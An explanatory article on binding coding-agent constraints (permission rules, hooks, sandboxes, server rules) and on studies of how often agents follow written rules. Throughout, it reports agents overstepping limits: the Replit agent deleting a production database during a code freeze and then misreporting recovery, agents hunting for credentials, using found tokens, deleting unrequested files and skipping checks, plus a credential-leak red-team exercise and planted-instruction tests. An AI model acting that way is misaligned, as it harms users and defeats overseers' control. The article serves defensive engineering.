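# Enforcing Coding-Agent Constraints Outside the Model

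## How a coding agent acts, and where a rule can be attached

A coding agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop, letting the model read and edit files and run commands on a computer. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two widely used examples. Developers give these agents tasks such as fixing a bug or updating a library, and the agents carry out most of the steps without further help. Developers also give them rules, such as running the tests before committing, leaving a certain directory alone, or staying away from the production database.

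A developer can write such a rule in an instruction file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, whose text is included in the model's input. The rule is then an advisory constraint, because it holds only if the model follows it. Alternatively, the developer can put the rule into code that stands between the model and the files or servers it acts on. The constraint is binding if nothing the model writes can overrule that code. Anthropic makes the same distinction in its Claude Code documentation, where it describes CLAUDE.md as "context, not enforced configuration". To block an action regardless of what the model decides, Anthropic tells users to write a pre-execution hook, a program that the agent software runs before the action.

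A rule outside the model can be attached in several quite different places, and its location determines what information it can use and who can switch it off.

### One command, from request to effect

Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a login bug and publish the fix, and the agent later tries to run `git push origin main`. Git is the program most software projects use to track versions of their code. This command sends changes from the developer's machine to the project's main branch on a server such as GitHub. Teams usually build releases from this shared branch.

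The harness, the program around the model, begins by building a prompt. Michael Bolin, an engineer at OpenAI, describes this process for Codex in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026). The prompt is a list of items, each with a role (system, developer, user or assistant, from highest to lowest priority) that indicates how much weight the model should give it. The list includes definitions of the available tools, a description of which folders Codex may write to, the user's standing instructions from several files, the current directory and finally the request itself. The model can read about the limit on writable folders in the prompt, but other code enforces it.

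A rule in the prompt is one sentence among many and cannot inspect anything. Anthropic advises keeping each CLAUDE.md under 200 lines because longer files reduce adherence. If two instructions conflict, the model may pick one arbitrarily. Rules that the user gives only in conversation can also disappear when the harness summarises a long session to save space, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. Anyone who can edit an instruction file can delete an advisory rule from it. An organisation can install a company-wide CLAUDE.md that individual developers cannot exclude, but it does not load if a developer starts a session with instruction files turned off.

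The model responds to the prompt with either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request to do one thing. In Codex, the tool call for the push would contain the tool's name (`shell`), the command, the directory to run it in and an identifier. Nothing has happened to the project yet, because the model has only produced text. Constraints at this stage come from training and from classifiers that screen what the model reads or writes. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* says that such measures change what an agent tends to do but not what it can do. A user cannot edit the training, but can switch to a different model.

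The harness now reads the tool call and either runs it or refuses. This is the earliest point where code can block the push. The harness has the tool's name, the full text of the command and the whole conversation, so it can compare the action with what the user asked for. Claude Code checks each call against permission rules, which are patterns in its settings that allow matching calls, deny them or make it ask the user first. Anthropic states that the harness, not the model, enforces these rules. A refusal does not stop the loop. The model receives a rejection message instead of a result, and Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* notes that it then typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed.

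The harness has no information about what a command will do once it starts. A rule against `git push` only checks the command's text. Anthropic warns that such a rule covers the form of the command that the model usually writes and is not a security boundary around the program. A script can also do things that don't appear in the command that launches it. Users can edit or remove their own permission rules, but an administrator can put rules in managed settings, which user settings, project settings and command-line options can't override.

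If the harness allows the push, it starts a shell, the shell starts git, and git opens files and a network connection. Each of those steps is a request to the operating system. A sandbox, a set of limits that the operating system places on a process and its children, can refuse these requests individually. It checks the path of the file or the destination of the connection, regardless of how the original command was worded. OpenAI explains that in Codex, programs such as git, package managers and test runners inherit the sandbox's limits. But the operating system has no access to the conversation, so it can't distinguish an edit the user asked for from one the user would not want.

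A sandbox also covers only the processes inside it. Bolin points out that the Codex sandbox applies to Codex's own shell tool, while tools from MCP servers (separate programs that offer an agent extra abilities) have to enforce their own limits. The University of Vermont warns its Claude Code users that the built-in sandbox governs shell commands and their child processes but not Claude Code's file-reading tool, which needs a permission rule. Whoever starts the session can usually turn the sandbox off. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides whether to sandbox each command, and Anthropic acknowledges that a tired user's approval can let a command run unsandboxed.

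Finally, git contacts the server. The server has the account behind the push, the target branch, the proposed changes and the results of any checks it has run on them. It enforces rules without any information about the laptop, so they apply equally to any agent and to a person typing by hand. Removing a rule requires administrative rights over the repository, which the agent may have if it works with an administrator's credentials. The drawback is that by the time the server refuses a push, everything the agent did on the developer's machine has already happened.

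The harness then adds the command's output, or the error, to the prompt and queries the model again. In an example from Anthropic, the model is asked to fix some failing tests. It runs the tests and gets three failures, reads two files, edits one of them, runs the tests again and reports success. The model has to follow an advisory rule at every tool call, and this example has five. Bolin notes that a single request can lead to hundreds.

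### What "harness" means

Many writers use "harness" for nearly everything outside the model. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines it as the software layer that surrounds a model with tools, sandboxes, memory, validators, permission boundaries and more. Anthropic's glossary includes the "execution environment" in its definition. Bolin uses the term more narrowly, for only the core loop and the logic that executes actions.

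The narrow sense of "harness" is better for comparing constraints because the layers fail separately. The harness builds the prompt, receives the requested actions and carries them out. The operating system controls what the resulting processes may access, and the git server controls what may enter the shared code. If a user tells the harness to stop asking for approval, the server's rules and any sandbox the user set up around the whole harness stay in force. If "harness" covered all these layers, "the harness enforces it" could refer to a line in the user's own settings file or a rule that only the head of the engineering department can lift.

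OpenAI's Codex documentation separates two of the layers, using "sandbox mode" for what Codex can technically do and "approval policy" for when it must ask first. Lecture slides from UT Austin make the same distinction between what the agent can touch and when it must ask, but add that Claude Code's permission rules control both at the level of tool calls, with the sandbox extending the boundary below that level.

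### Principles from 1975

The reasoning behind binding constraints is much older than language models. In 1975, the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder listed design principles for protecting information in shared computers. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues, 2026) applies several of these principles to coding agents, and three of them matter most here.

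Least privilege means every program and user should work with only the permissions the job requires, which limits the damage from an accident or error. Denial by default means a system should refuse access unless a rule grants it. Saltzer and Schroeder argued for this because a mistake in a list of permissions tends to block something legitimate, and somebody soon complains, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions tends to let something through, and nobody may notice. Complete mediation means the system checks every access to every object, including during start-up and recovery.

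A coding agent with ordinary settings falls far short of these principles. Anthropic tells users that Claude Code can run any command they could run themselves. Hegelich and colleagues observe that agents inherit the user's access to files, credentials and the network, which reverses the principle of denying access by default. The agents then read text from strangers. Hegelich and colleagues would separate the two roles, so that "intelligence may propose actions, but it must never define its own authority."

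An instruction file does not advance any of the three principles. The agent keeps all of its permissions, actions are still allowed by default, and no code checks the agent's access. Permission rules in the harness can check every tool call, but not the separate file and network operations inside a running command. A sandbox can check those operations for the processes it covers.

Hegelich and colleagues go further and argue that security is a property of a system's architecture, not of an individual model's behaviour. That seems too strong for coding work, because a developer wants the agent to edit source files, and no access rule can distinguish a good edit to a permitted file from a bad one. Anthropic's engineers also put containment first, but they expect to rely more on the model's own defences where the environment can't be restricted.

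Saltzer and Schroeder also observed that to find out whether a person can read a file, one must check the file's permissions, whether that person can change them, and whether that person can change who is allowed to change them. The same check applies to a coding agent, because an agent that can write to the file holding its own rules can remove them. Claude Code normally prompts the user before a write to its settings directory, but Anthropic notes that a permission-skipping mode, in which the agent acts without approval prompts, drops this prompt too. Anthropic recommends the mode only inside an isolated environment such as a container, and administrators can disable it through managed settings.

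### Why an agent breaks a rule

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action, drawing partly on an internal incident log.

Overeagerness is the hardest to spot, since the agent understands the goal but goes further towards it than the user would approve of. In one logged case, a deployment command failed a preliminary check, and the agent reran it without the check. In another, the agent hit an authentication error and began searching the machine for other credentials. With an honest mistake, the agent misjudges what an action will affect, for instance by treating a shared resource as a test copy. Prompt injection is hostile text in a file, web page or command output that the agent reads as instructions. The remaining cause is a misaligned model, one that pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote that it was not seeing this in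 practice at the time, though it tests every model for it before release.

These causes call for different treatment in training. Clearer instructions might help with an honest mistake but would do little against an injection. A binding constraint works regardless of the cause. Anthropic points out that an agent cannot leak credentials that are not in the environment where it runs, whether the cause is a user, an attacker or the model's own inventiveness.

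In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with a prompt that looked like routine setup work but included an instruction to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instruction came from the user, a classifier that detects departures from the user's wishes had nothing to flag, and the engineers remark that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same. They concluded that only limits on the environment would have stopped the leak, either by blocking the outgoing connection or by keeping the credentials file out of Claude's reach.

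A limit that blocks an action regardless of its cause also blocks that action when it is harmless and the user wants it. Claude Code's auto mode tries to avoid this by having a second model judge each risky call against what the user authorised. The agent cannot overrule the second model's verdict, but that verdict is sometimes wrong.

Users break rules as well. Anthropic counts user misuse as a separate risk, including when someone asks the agent to get around a check they find annoying. A user can still be able to switch off a constraint that the model cannot bypass, which may be acceptable on a hobby project but not at a bank.

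### Four example rules

Four common rules show how the mechanisms differ. Each rule forbids a different kind of event, and code can detect each kind in different places.

| Rule | Event that breaks it | Where code can refuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Do not commit when checks fail | Git records a commit although the tests fail | The harness or git on the developer's machine; the server can only refuse to merge the commit later |
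| Do not edit the tests directory | Any program writes to a file under that path | The harness, for its own editing tool; the operating system, for every program it confines |
| Do not push to the main branch | The shared branch on the server changes | The harness, from the command's text; the server, from the change itself |
| Do not send code to unknown hosts | A process opens a connection to an unapproved address | The operating system, or a proxy that all traffic must pass through |

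The rule about commits is harder to enforce than a rule about paths or branch names, which a program can read directly, because a program has to run the checks to find out whether they pass. A pass means little if the agent is allowed to rewrite the tests, which is a good reason to adopt the rule about the tests directory as well. The rule about unknown hosts requires someone to list the known ones first. By default, the classifier in Anthropic's auto mode trusts only the repository the agent is working in, and users add their company's other services by hand.

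## How reliably agents follow written rules

A line in an instruction file is easy to write, so the case for stronger constraints depends on how often agents break the rules they read. Most of the measurements date from 2026. Measured compliance ranges from 0% to nearly 100%, and much of the difference comes from what the rule requires.

### Rules in real projects

*Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) compared the instruction files of 268 repositories with 6,541 commits that GitHub Copilot, Claude Code and Codex made while those files were in force. A language model extracted instructions from the files, and another model wrote a small program for each one to judge whether a commit complied. If an instruction required camelCase method names, for example, the program would check the method names in the changed files.

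Of 14,902 candidate instructions, the researchers kept the 6,552 that were explicit, described something an agent could do and left a trace in the project's files. They obtained a usable program for 4,123 of these, and 2,053 of those applied to at least one commit.

Averaged over those 2,053 instructions, agents complied 59.8% of the time, but few instructions had compliance rates near that average. Agents followed 54.4% of them in every relevant commit and 37.3% in none. This is partly because about a quarter of the instructions applied to a single commit and could only score 0% or 100%. But when Voria and colleagues kept only the instructions with at least five relevant commits, 86.2% still scored 0% or 100%. Copilot complied more often (66.0%) than Claude Code (52.2%) or Codex (51.2%), although the gap with Codex is based on a small sample.

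These figures are rough, because only 71.3% of the 94 programs the researchers checked by hand correctly tested what the instruction required. The most common mistake was treating an example from the instruction file as a literal requirement. Such a program could report a violation in commit after commit even though the agent had followed the rule, so some of the 37.3% may be measurement error. Other programs erred in the agent's favour by reporting compliance whenever they found nothing to check.

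The study also provides little evidence about the rules that people most want to enforce. A commit doesn't show whether the agent ran the linter (a program that checks code for common mistakes) beforehand, and only 18 security instructions reached the final comparison.

### File length, conflicting rules and long sessions

*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) examines what makes an agent miss a rule, using 1,650 Claude Code sessions and one trivial instruction. The agent had to begin every function it wrote or changed with the comment `// @tracked`. No model produced this comment in sessions without an instruction file, so every instance was a response to the rule.

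McMillan varied the length of the file (25 to 500 lines), the position of the rule within it, the number of instruction files, and whether a second file contradicted the rule. None of these had a detectable effect on compliance, which stayed between 60% and about 68% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the main model in the experiment. The data favour there being no effect for length and contradiction, but for position and the number of files they only rule out differences of more than about 6 percentage points. These results don't support Anthropic's advice to keep CLAUDE.md under 200 lines, though files much longer than those tested might still reduce compliance.

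The task mattered far more. Agents tagged 45.1% of the functions when they refactored an existing sidebar and 71.3% when they built a new dashboard of similar size.

Compliance also fell as a session went on. With each further function, the odds that the agent would add the comment fell by 5.6% on average. At a constant rate, the odds would drop by about 44% over ten functions, taking an agent from 75% compliance to roughly 63%. The actual decline was uneven, with the odds falling by about 17% per function in the dashboard task and showing no overall downward trend in another task. In sessions with at least one omission, the first occurred at a median of the fourth function. McMillan noticed the pattern only during the analysis and describes it as exploratory.

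*MTAC-IFBench* (Wen, Wang et al., 2026) found a similar decline over longer conversations. It tested 11 models on 100 software projects, each with about seven rounds of requests and roughly 13 constraints per round. The best model, GLM-5.2, met 85.8% of the constraints in the first two rounds and 76.1% in the ninth and tenth. Compliance fell less for constraints in an instruction file than for those in the user's messages, which is a good reason to put standing rules in the file. The models were nearly perfect on static constraints such as file encoding, but did much worse on exact quantities and the order of steps.

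### Rules that ask the agent to stop

Some open-source projects have written rules in response to a flood of AI-written contributions. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, gave four agents 106 real issues from 49 such projects. Some of the projects ban AI contributions, while others require contributors to disclose AI help, run certain checks before submitting, or leave a particular step to a human. Each agent received the repository, including its rules, and a request to fix the issue.

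Without further prompting, no agent declined to contribute because of a ban, and none left the reserved step to a human. The agents had mostly not read the rules, opening the relevant policy file in only 12 of 347 runs, not counting the AGENTS.md file that harnesses load automatically.

But not having read the rule doesn't fully explain the result. Yang and colleagues reran most of the issues with the exact clause quoted in AGENTS.md. In a separate test, when an agent had broken a rule unaided, they told it which clause it had violated and asked it to fix the submission. The table gives the lowest and highest rates among the four agents.

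| What the rule asks | Complied unaided | Complied with the clause quoted | Complied after being told of the violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not contribute | 0% | 0–10% | 0–23% |
| Leave a step to a human | 0% | No usable estimate | 0–33% |
| Disclose AI help | 17–40% | 20–77% | 55–97% |
| Run the required checks | 4–92% | 8–92% | 90–100% |

Agents readily added a missing step when someone pointed it out, but they rarely withdrew finished work. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which Yang and colleagues describe as the strongest model they ran, never withdrew its contribution in the 30 runs where they told it to.

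A ban on contributing is an unusual rule because it conflicts with the user's entire request. An agent that puts that request ahead of a file in the repository may be doing what its makers intended. The zero rates of unaided refusal therefore partly reflect whose instructions an agent puts first. The hand-off figures rest on only nine or ten runs per agent, and an agent that scored zero out of nine could still have a true rate of about a third. Still, a project that wants to keep AI contributions out can't rely on the agents to stay away. Yang and colleagues recommend a control on the project's side, such as a required human review.

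### A rules file compared with a gate

In these experiments, nothing outside the model could refuse an action. Dhuri (2026), an independent researcher, compared a written rule with an enforcement gate that could, in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*. Dhuri published the hypotheses and analysis code before testing four agents: Claude Code, Codex CLI, Google's Gemini CLI, and OpenCode running a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

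The four agents did ordinary programming tasks in small repositories, and hidden tests measured the quality of their work. The agents had no instruction file, a 278-word rules file, or a neutral file of about the same length with no checkable rules. Dhuri switched off every permission prompt to study the effect of the file alone.

Three of the agents also faced four boundaries, each in five repositories. Gemini CLI missed this part because Dhuri's prepaid credit had run out. The boundaries were:

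- a refused endpoint, where the approved address of a web service turned the agent away and the documentation mentioned an older route marked "do not use";
- a destructive route, where the agent's own access token did not work, while a more powerful token and a destructive administrative command were within reach;
- a planted instruction, where text that the agent had to read told it to send its token to another address;
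- a planted package, where a file in the repository recommended an invented software package for a job that needed none.

For these runs, the rules file contained one additional rule about the boundary in question.

The gate was a filter between the agent and a simulated web service. It had a fixed list of forbidden requests for each repository, and it refused and logged any request on the list. It did not use a model to decide. The package boundary had no gate because it did not involve the web service.

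Because of an error in Dhuri's script, the experiment can't show whether the rules file changes how often an agent crosses an open boundary. Dhuri had planned to run the no-file and rules-file conditions both with and without the gate, but at the three web-service boundaries the script ran them only with the gate, and it ran the neutral file only without it. The results still show how often agents tried to cross a boundary. The table counts runs with at least one forbidden action, out of 15 in each cell.

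| Boundary | No file | Rules file | Neutral file, no gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused endpoint | 1 tried, gate blocked it | 0 | 1 reached the service |
| Destructive route | 0 | 1 tried, gate blocked it | 3 reached the service, which refused them |
| Planted instruction | 2 tried, gate blocked them | 1 tried, gate blocked it | 3 reached the service, 2 of them with the token |
| Planted package (no gate in any condition) | 0 | 0 | 1 added the package |

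OpenCode made all five blocked attempts, a total of 11 requests. Claude Code and Codex CLI sent no forbidden requests in their 60 runs behind the gate. Without the gate, seven runs reached the service, six by OpenCode and one by Codex CLI, which also added the package.

Three attempts without the file and two with it are too few to support any conclusion about the file. Even a count of zero in 15 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 22%, and Dhuri had decided in advance to issue no verdict on fewer than 20 runs. Agents also mostly stayed within the boundaries without the file, so it had few violations to prevent. The gate's perfect record is less surprising than it looks because Dhuri wrote both the boundaries and the list of forbidden requests. To build this kind of gate, a team must be able to list its forbidden requests in advance.

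One behaviour did change with the rules file. In all five runs without a file, OpenCode used the powerful token it had found, and it did so in four of five runs with the neutral file. The rules file prohibited using any credential the agent had not been given for the task. With that file, OpenCode tried a found token once, and the gate blocked the request. The rule plausibly made a difference, though there were only five runs per condition.

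Codex CLI did much worse on the ordinary programming tasks when it had the rules file, passing 67.7% of the hidden tests, compared with 99.0% without a file and 100% with the neutral file. The other three agents' pass rates changed by less than 2.5 points. Two of the rules conflicted. One required an idempotency key, a code that lets a server recognise a repeated request, in any handler that a caller might retry. The other was to implement exactly what the task asked. Codex CLI required the key in parts of the program where the task had not mentioned it, so the hidden tests, which never sent a key, failed. In 11 of its 36 steps, it reported the task complete and passed all of its own tests but failed more than half of the hidden ones.

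Codex CLI was arguably the most obedient of the four agents here, because the file also told them to choose the strictest reading of anything ambiguous. A badly drafted rule caused this loss, so better compliance would not have prevented it. Dhuri could not weigh the loss against any benefit, because the agents produced none of the bugs that Dhuri's checkers looked for, with or without the file.

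### Less conspicuous oversteps

Dhuri's boundaries were fairly obvious, and agents overstep less obvious ones much more often. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) built about 7,400 small tasks, such as completing a function or deleting a file, and examined what else the agents did while working on them. The boundary in these tests was the scope of the request itself.

On function-completion jobs, the open-source harness smolagents with GPT-5 changed the function's existing description in 50.5% of cases, although it should have left that text alone. OpenHands, another open-source harness, did so in 59.3% of cases with the same model. On file-management jobs, smolagents and OpenHands with GPT-5 deleted files that nobody had asked them to delete in 24% and 16.5% of cases, respectively. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed the description in only 2.2% of function-completion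 cases, but in 9.8% it altered the environment more than the job required, which can mean installing packages or changing system settings.

Do and colleagues also report unneeded changes to the environment in as many as 53% of cases and a failure to read the right files in as many as 98.5%. A language model judged both measures. The second figure is less alarming than it sounds because it also counts agents that read more files than they needed. The tested models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave better.

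Do and colleagues argue that such failures come from how agents use their tools, and that better prompts would not fix them. They combined written guidelines with purpose-built tools, which cut misbehaviour by 52% for smolagents and 32% for OpenHands. These totals do not separate the effect of the tools from that of the guidelines.

### Small error rates over many actions

An agent that nearly always follows a rule can still be likely to break it during a long task. Suppose the agent complies with probability *p* at each action and the actions are independent. The chance that it completes *n* actions without a violation is then *p* multiplied by itself *n* times:

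P(no violation) = pⁿ

With *p* = 0.99 and *n* = 100, the chance that the agent complies at every action is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Over 300 actions, it falls to about 5%. To have a 99% chance of completing 100 actions without a violation, the agent would have to comply 99.99% of the time at each one. Tasks of this length are realistic, because one request to Codex can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

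Independence is a doubtful assumption, though. An agent that has misread a rule will probably break it every time it comes up, which is consistent with Voria and colleagues' split between rules that agents always follow and rules they never follow. In an extreme case, if 1% of sessions broke the rule at every action and the rest never broke it, the agent would still comply in 99% of all actions, but the chance of a session with no violations would be 99% instead of 37%.

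The data from Wen and colleagues lie between these extremes. GLM-5.2 met 80.4% of individual constraints. If its failures were independent, it would meet all 13 or so constraints in a round about 6% of the time, but it did so 12.7% of the time. Some rounds were probably harder than others, which would also make failures cluster.

Clustering leaves the average number of violations unchanged but concentrates them in fewer, worse sessions. That may suit a team that fears a single deleted database better than one worried about occasional style errors, because the first team cares mainly about whether any violation happens at all. Other departures from the simple model make things worse. If compliance falls during a session, as McMillan observed, an average from short tasks will overstate compliance on long ones. Prompt injections also differ from random errors, because an attacker can look for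 wording that works and reuse it.

### Two agents and a destructive command

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. Replit also hosts its users' programs and databases. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning that the agent should make no more changes, but the agent ran commands that wiped the production database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. It then wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback could not recover the data. Lemkin got the data back.

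The freeze existed only as text in a conversation, and the agent still had access to the live database. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. Replit began automatically separating development and production databases so that an agent working in development would not touch live data. Masad also pointed to one-click restoration from backups and promised a planning mode that would let users talk to the agent without it changing their code. The separation and the planning mode both limit what the agent can do, so neither relies on the agent following a written freeze.

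In one of Dhuri's runs from October 2026, OpenCode was working on a scheduling program, and its AGENTS.md required a second operator to confirm any destructive call before it was made. Without that confirmation, OpenCode sent seven requests to a route that would have purged a simulated calendar. The gate refused them all, and the run's public logs record each refusal. In its final message, OpenCode cited the AGENTS.md rule and acknowledged that the confirmation was missing. So the agent had the rule in its context and could apply it correctly, but did so only after seven attempts.

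### Turning rules into checks

If a rule is precise enough, a developer can keep its wording and add code that tests whether the agent followed it. Reshabh K Sharma's *ContextCov* (2026) describes a system that automatically compiles the rules in an AGENTS.md file into executable checks outside the model. According to Dhuri, compliance was 88.3% with the checks and 67.0% when the same rules appeared only in the prompt.

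The remaining violations show that turning a rule into a check doesn't guarantee compliance. One likely weak point is the translation from rule to program, since nearly three in ten of the programs Voria and colleagues inspected did not correctly test the instruction they came from. A team that used such programs to block commits would also block good work.

*Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) compares rules and checks in daily use. Over six weeks, three agent tools edited a personal repository of notes, job applications and scripts, and the author collected 118 failures. In one, an agent put an em dash in a cover letter although its instructions prohibited them. The author then added a check that rejects any commit of a letter containing one.

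Hassanzadeh Aliabadi later recreated five of the failures, with and without their fixes, and ran each version three times. In one, the agent created a new skill (a file of instructions for a particular task) but did not update the number of skills stated elsewhere. This failure returned when the author removed the check for it, and the check stopped it in every run. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 overestimated how long a task would take, and a written rule about estimating did not change this. But with the newer Sonnet 5.5, most of the failures that the author could recreate did not return even without their fixes. Better models may therefore make some rules and checks unnecessary, although three runs of each version in one person's repository are weak evidence.

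### What written instructions can do

Many instructions can't be turned into automated checks. In the sample that Voria and colleagues examined by hand, 1,145 instructions were explicit and described something an agent could do, but only 585 of them left evidence in the files that a program could inspect. The harness could check some of the others, such as an instruction to run the linter, while the agent works. But no simple program can decide whether a variable name is clear or whether an error message would help a confused user. A team can put such preferences in an instruction file and expect the agent to use some judgement.

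Instructions also have large effects, even if they are unreliable. In McMillan's experiment, 67.7% of functions had the required comment when agents had a 250-line instruction file, compared with 0% without one. Dhuri cites an experiment by Xiaonan Xu and Wenjing Wu (2026) in which outdated instruction files contradicted the project's code. Adding one sentence to the file increased how often agents followed the code from 4.2% of choices to 91.4%. Instructions can also be inexpensive. Dhuri's rules file added about 3 cents to a series of Claude Code tasks that otherwise cost 78 cents.

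A written rule can also explain a limit that code enforces. An agent that knows why it was refused is more likely to choose an acceptable approach on its next try. The agents that Yang and colleagues tested usually ran the required checks once a message told them which clause they had broken. It therefore makes sense to state a rule in the instruction file even when a gate already enforces it. In its final message about the calendar, OpenCode used information from AGENTS.md to explain the refusal to the user and name the missing confirmation.

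## Hooks and permission rules that check each tool call

The gate in Dhuri's experiment was a filter for one simulated web service. Coding agents come with two more general ways to refuse a tool call. Permission rules compare the call's text with a pattern, and pre-execution hooks pass the call to a program.

### Permission rules

A permission rule in Claude Code consists of a tool's name, usually followed by a pattern in parentheses. Users keep their rules in a settings file in JSON, a common text format for structured data. This example extends one in Anthropic's *Configure permissions*:

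```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "allow": ["Bash(npm run *)", "Bash(git commit *)"],
    "ask":   ["Bash(git clean *)"],
    "deny":  ["Bash(git push *)", "Edit(/tests/**)"]
  }
}
```

`Bash` is the tool that runs shell commands, and `*` stands for any text. With these settings, Claude Code runs npm scripts and git commits without asking. It asks the user before running `git clean`, which deletes files that git doesn't track. It blocks edits to the project's tests directory and commands that begin with `git push`.

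Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match, regardless of which rule is more specific. In Anthropic's example, a deny rule for `aws *` covers every command of Amazon's cloud tool. It blocks `aws s3 ls`, which only lists stored files, even if an allow rule names that exact command. This makes it inconvenient to ban a family of commands with one exception, but it also prevents anyone from reopening a denied command by adding an allow rule somewhere else.

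Claude Code also applies allow and deny rules differently to compound commands and symbolic links. It splits a command such as `npm test && git push` into its parts and runs the whole command without a prompt only if every part is allowed or is on a built-in list of read-only commands. A single denied part is enough to block the whole command. For symbolic links, which are files that point to other files, an allow rule applies only if both the link and its target match, while a deny rule applies if either matches.

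Some rules look correct but don't protect anything. Claude Code accepts the rule `Write(docs/**)` but never matches it against an edit, because `Edit` rules cover all the editing tools. The rule `Edit(/tests/**)` protects the project's tests when it is in the project's settings, but in a user's personal settings it refers to a folder inside the user's `.claude` directory. The surest way to find such a mistake is to ask the agent to perform the forbidden action.

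Even a correct `Edit` rule covers only the built-in editing tools and the shell commands that Claude Code recognises as writing to files, such as `sed` and `tee`. It doesn't cover a program that opens the file itself, and Anthropic refers users to the sandbox for that case.

### Codex's prefix rules

Codex has a similar feature, which OpenAI's *Rules* describes as experimental. A rule against pushing could look like this:

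```python
prefix_rule(
    pattern = ["git", "push"],
    decision = "forbidden",
    justification = "Leave pushing to a person. Commit locally instead.",
    match = ["git push origin main"],
    not_match = ["git status"],
)
```

Codex treats a command as a list of words and compares the start of that list with each rule's pattern. A rule's decision can be `allow`, `prompt` or `forbidden`, and if several rules match, the strictest decision applies. As in Claude Code, a narrow permission therefore can't override a broad ban.

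In Codex, however, an allow rule grants more. It lets a matching command run outside the sandbox without a prompt, so a carelessly written rule removes both protections.

When Codex loads the file, it uses the last two fields as tests, checking that the rule matches the first example and not the second. This would expose a pattern that never matches anything, like the `Write` rule above. The justification may appear in the rejection message, where it can point the model to an acceptable alternative.

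Codex splits a shell script into separate commands only when the script consists of plain words joined by simple operators. It treats anything more complicated as one command. An allow rule for `git add` therefore can't approve another command in the same script. But forbidden rules can't match an individual command inside a complicated script, so the sandbox has to restrict that command.

### How a hook handles a tool call

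A permission rule can only compare text, while a hook can look up information such as the current git branch or the latest version of a software package. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* describes how a hook runs in Claude Code, a process that starts with an event.

Users can attach hooks to more than 30 events in Claude Code, such as the start of a session or a change to a settings file. The event for checking tool calls is `PreToolUse`, which occurs after the model produces a call and before the harness carries it out. A `PostToolUse` hook runs after the call has run and can't undo it.

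A matcher then limits the hook to certain tools. For example, `Bash` covers shell commands, and `Edit|Write` covers two editing tools. Users can also add an `if` condition, written in permission rule syntax, to run the hook only for certain commands, such as git commands.

If the call matches, Claude Code starts the hook and sends it JSON containing the tool's name and input, the current directory, the permission mode and the location of the conversation transcript. The hook can base its decision on any of these. The hook has ten minutes to finish by default.

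The hook signals its decision with its exit code, the number a program returns when it ends. Code 0 lets the call go on to the ordinary permission check, and code 2 blocks it. For finer control, the hook can exit with 0 and print a JSON decision to allow the call, deny it, ask the user or, in automated runs, defer it until another program supplies an answer. The hook can also rewrite the call's input, in which case Claude Code applies its permission rules to the new version.

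When a hook blocks a call, Claude Code passes the hook's error message to the model. If several hooks match the same call, Claude Code runs them in parallel and applies the most restrictive decision, according to Anthropic's guide to hooks. If one hook blocks the call, the others still run, so a logging hook still records it.

Hooks can add to the permission rules but can't weaken them. A hook that returns "allow" doesn't override a deny rule, and an allow rule doesn't override a hook's refusal. Anthropic lists the order of checks in the Agent SDK, its library for building custom agents, as hooks, deny rules, ask rules, the permission mode, allow rules and finally a function in the developer's own program. Because hooks and deny rules come before the permission mode, their refusals stand even in a mode that skips permission prompts. A hook's refusal also stands in such a mode in Claude Code.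 A user can therefore turn off prompts and still block certain tool calls.

Other harnesses use different mechanisms to check tool calls. In OpenCode, the developer writes a plugin that throws an error to abort the call (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, *YUL*, 2026).

### A hook that refuses to skip the checks

Many projects use git hooks, scripts that git itself runs on the developer's machine, to test code at each commit. Git has a documented flag, `--no-verify`, that skips them. Developers use it for unfinished work, but an agent that wants to complete its task may use it when a check fails. The following pre-execution hook refuses such a commit. The first part goes into the project's `.claude/settings.json`:

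```json
{
  "hooks": {
    "PreToolUse": [
      {
        "matcher": "Bash",
        "hooks": [
          {
            "type": "command",
            "command": "${CLAUDE_PROJECT_DIR}/.claude/hooks/keep-checks.sh",
            "args": [],
            "timeout": 10,
            "onFailure": "block"
          }
        ]
      }
    ]
  }
}
```

The second part is the script, adapted from Anthropic's example of a hook that blocks file deletion:

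```bash
#!/bin/bash
command=$(jq -r '.tool_input.command') || exit 2

if [[ "$command" == *"git commit"* && "$command" == *"--no-verify"* ]]; then
  echo "Blocked: commits must run the project's checks. Fix the failing check, then commit without --no-verify." >&2
  exit 2
fi

exit 0
```

Suppose a test fails and the agent tries to commit anyway. Claude Code starts the script and sends it this input, shown here without a few fields:

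```json
{
  "session_id": "abc123",
  "cwd": "/home/user/my-project",
  "permission_mode": "default",
  "hook_event_name": "PreToolUse",
  "tool_name": "Bash",
  "tool_input": {
    "command": "git commit --no-verify -m 'Fix login redirect'",
    "description": "Commit the login fix"
  }
}
```

The script uses `jq`, a small program for reading JSON, to extract the command. It finds both pieces of text, prints its message and exits with code 2. Claude Code doesn't run the commit. The model receives this as the tool's error:

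```text
PreToolUse:Bash hook error: [${CLAUDE_PROJECT_DIR}/.claude/hooks/keep-checks.sh]: Blocked: commits must run the project's checks. Fix the failing check, then commit without --no-verify.
```

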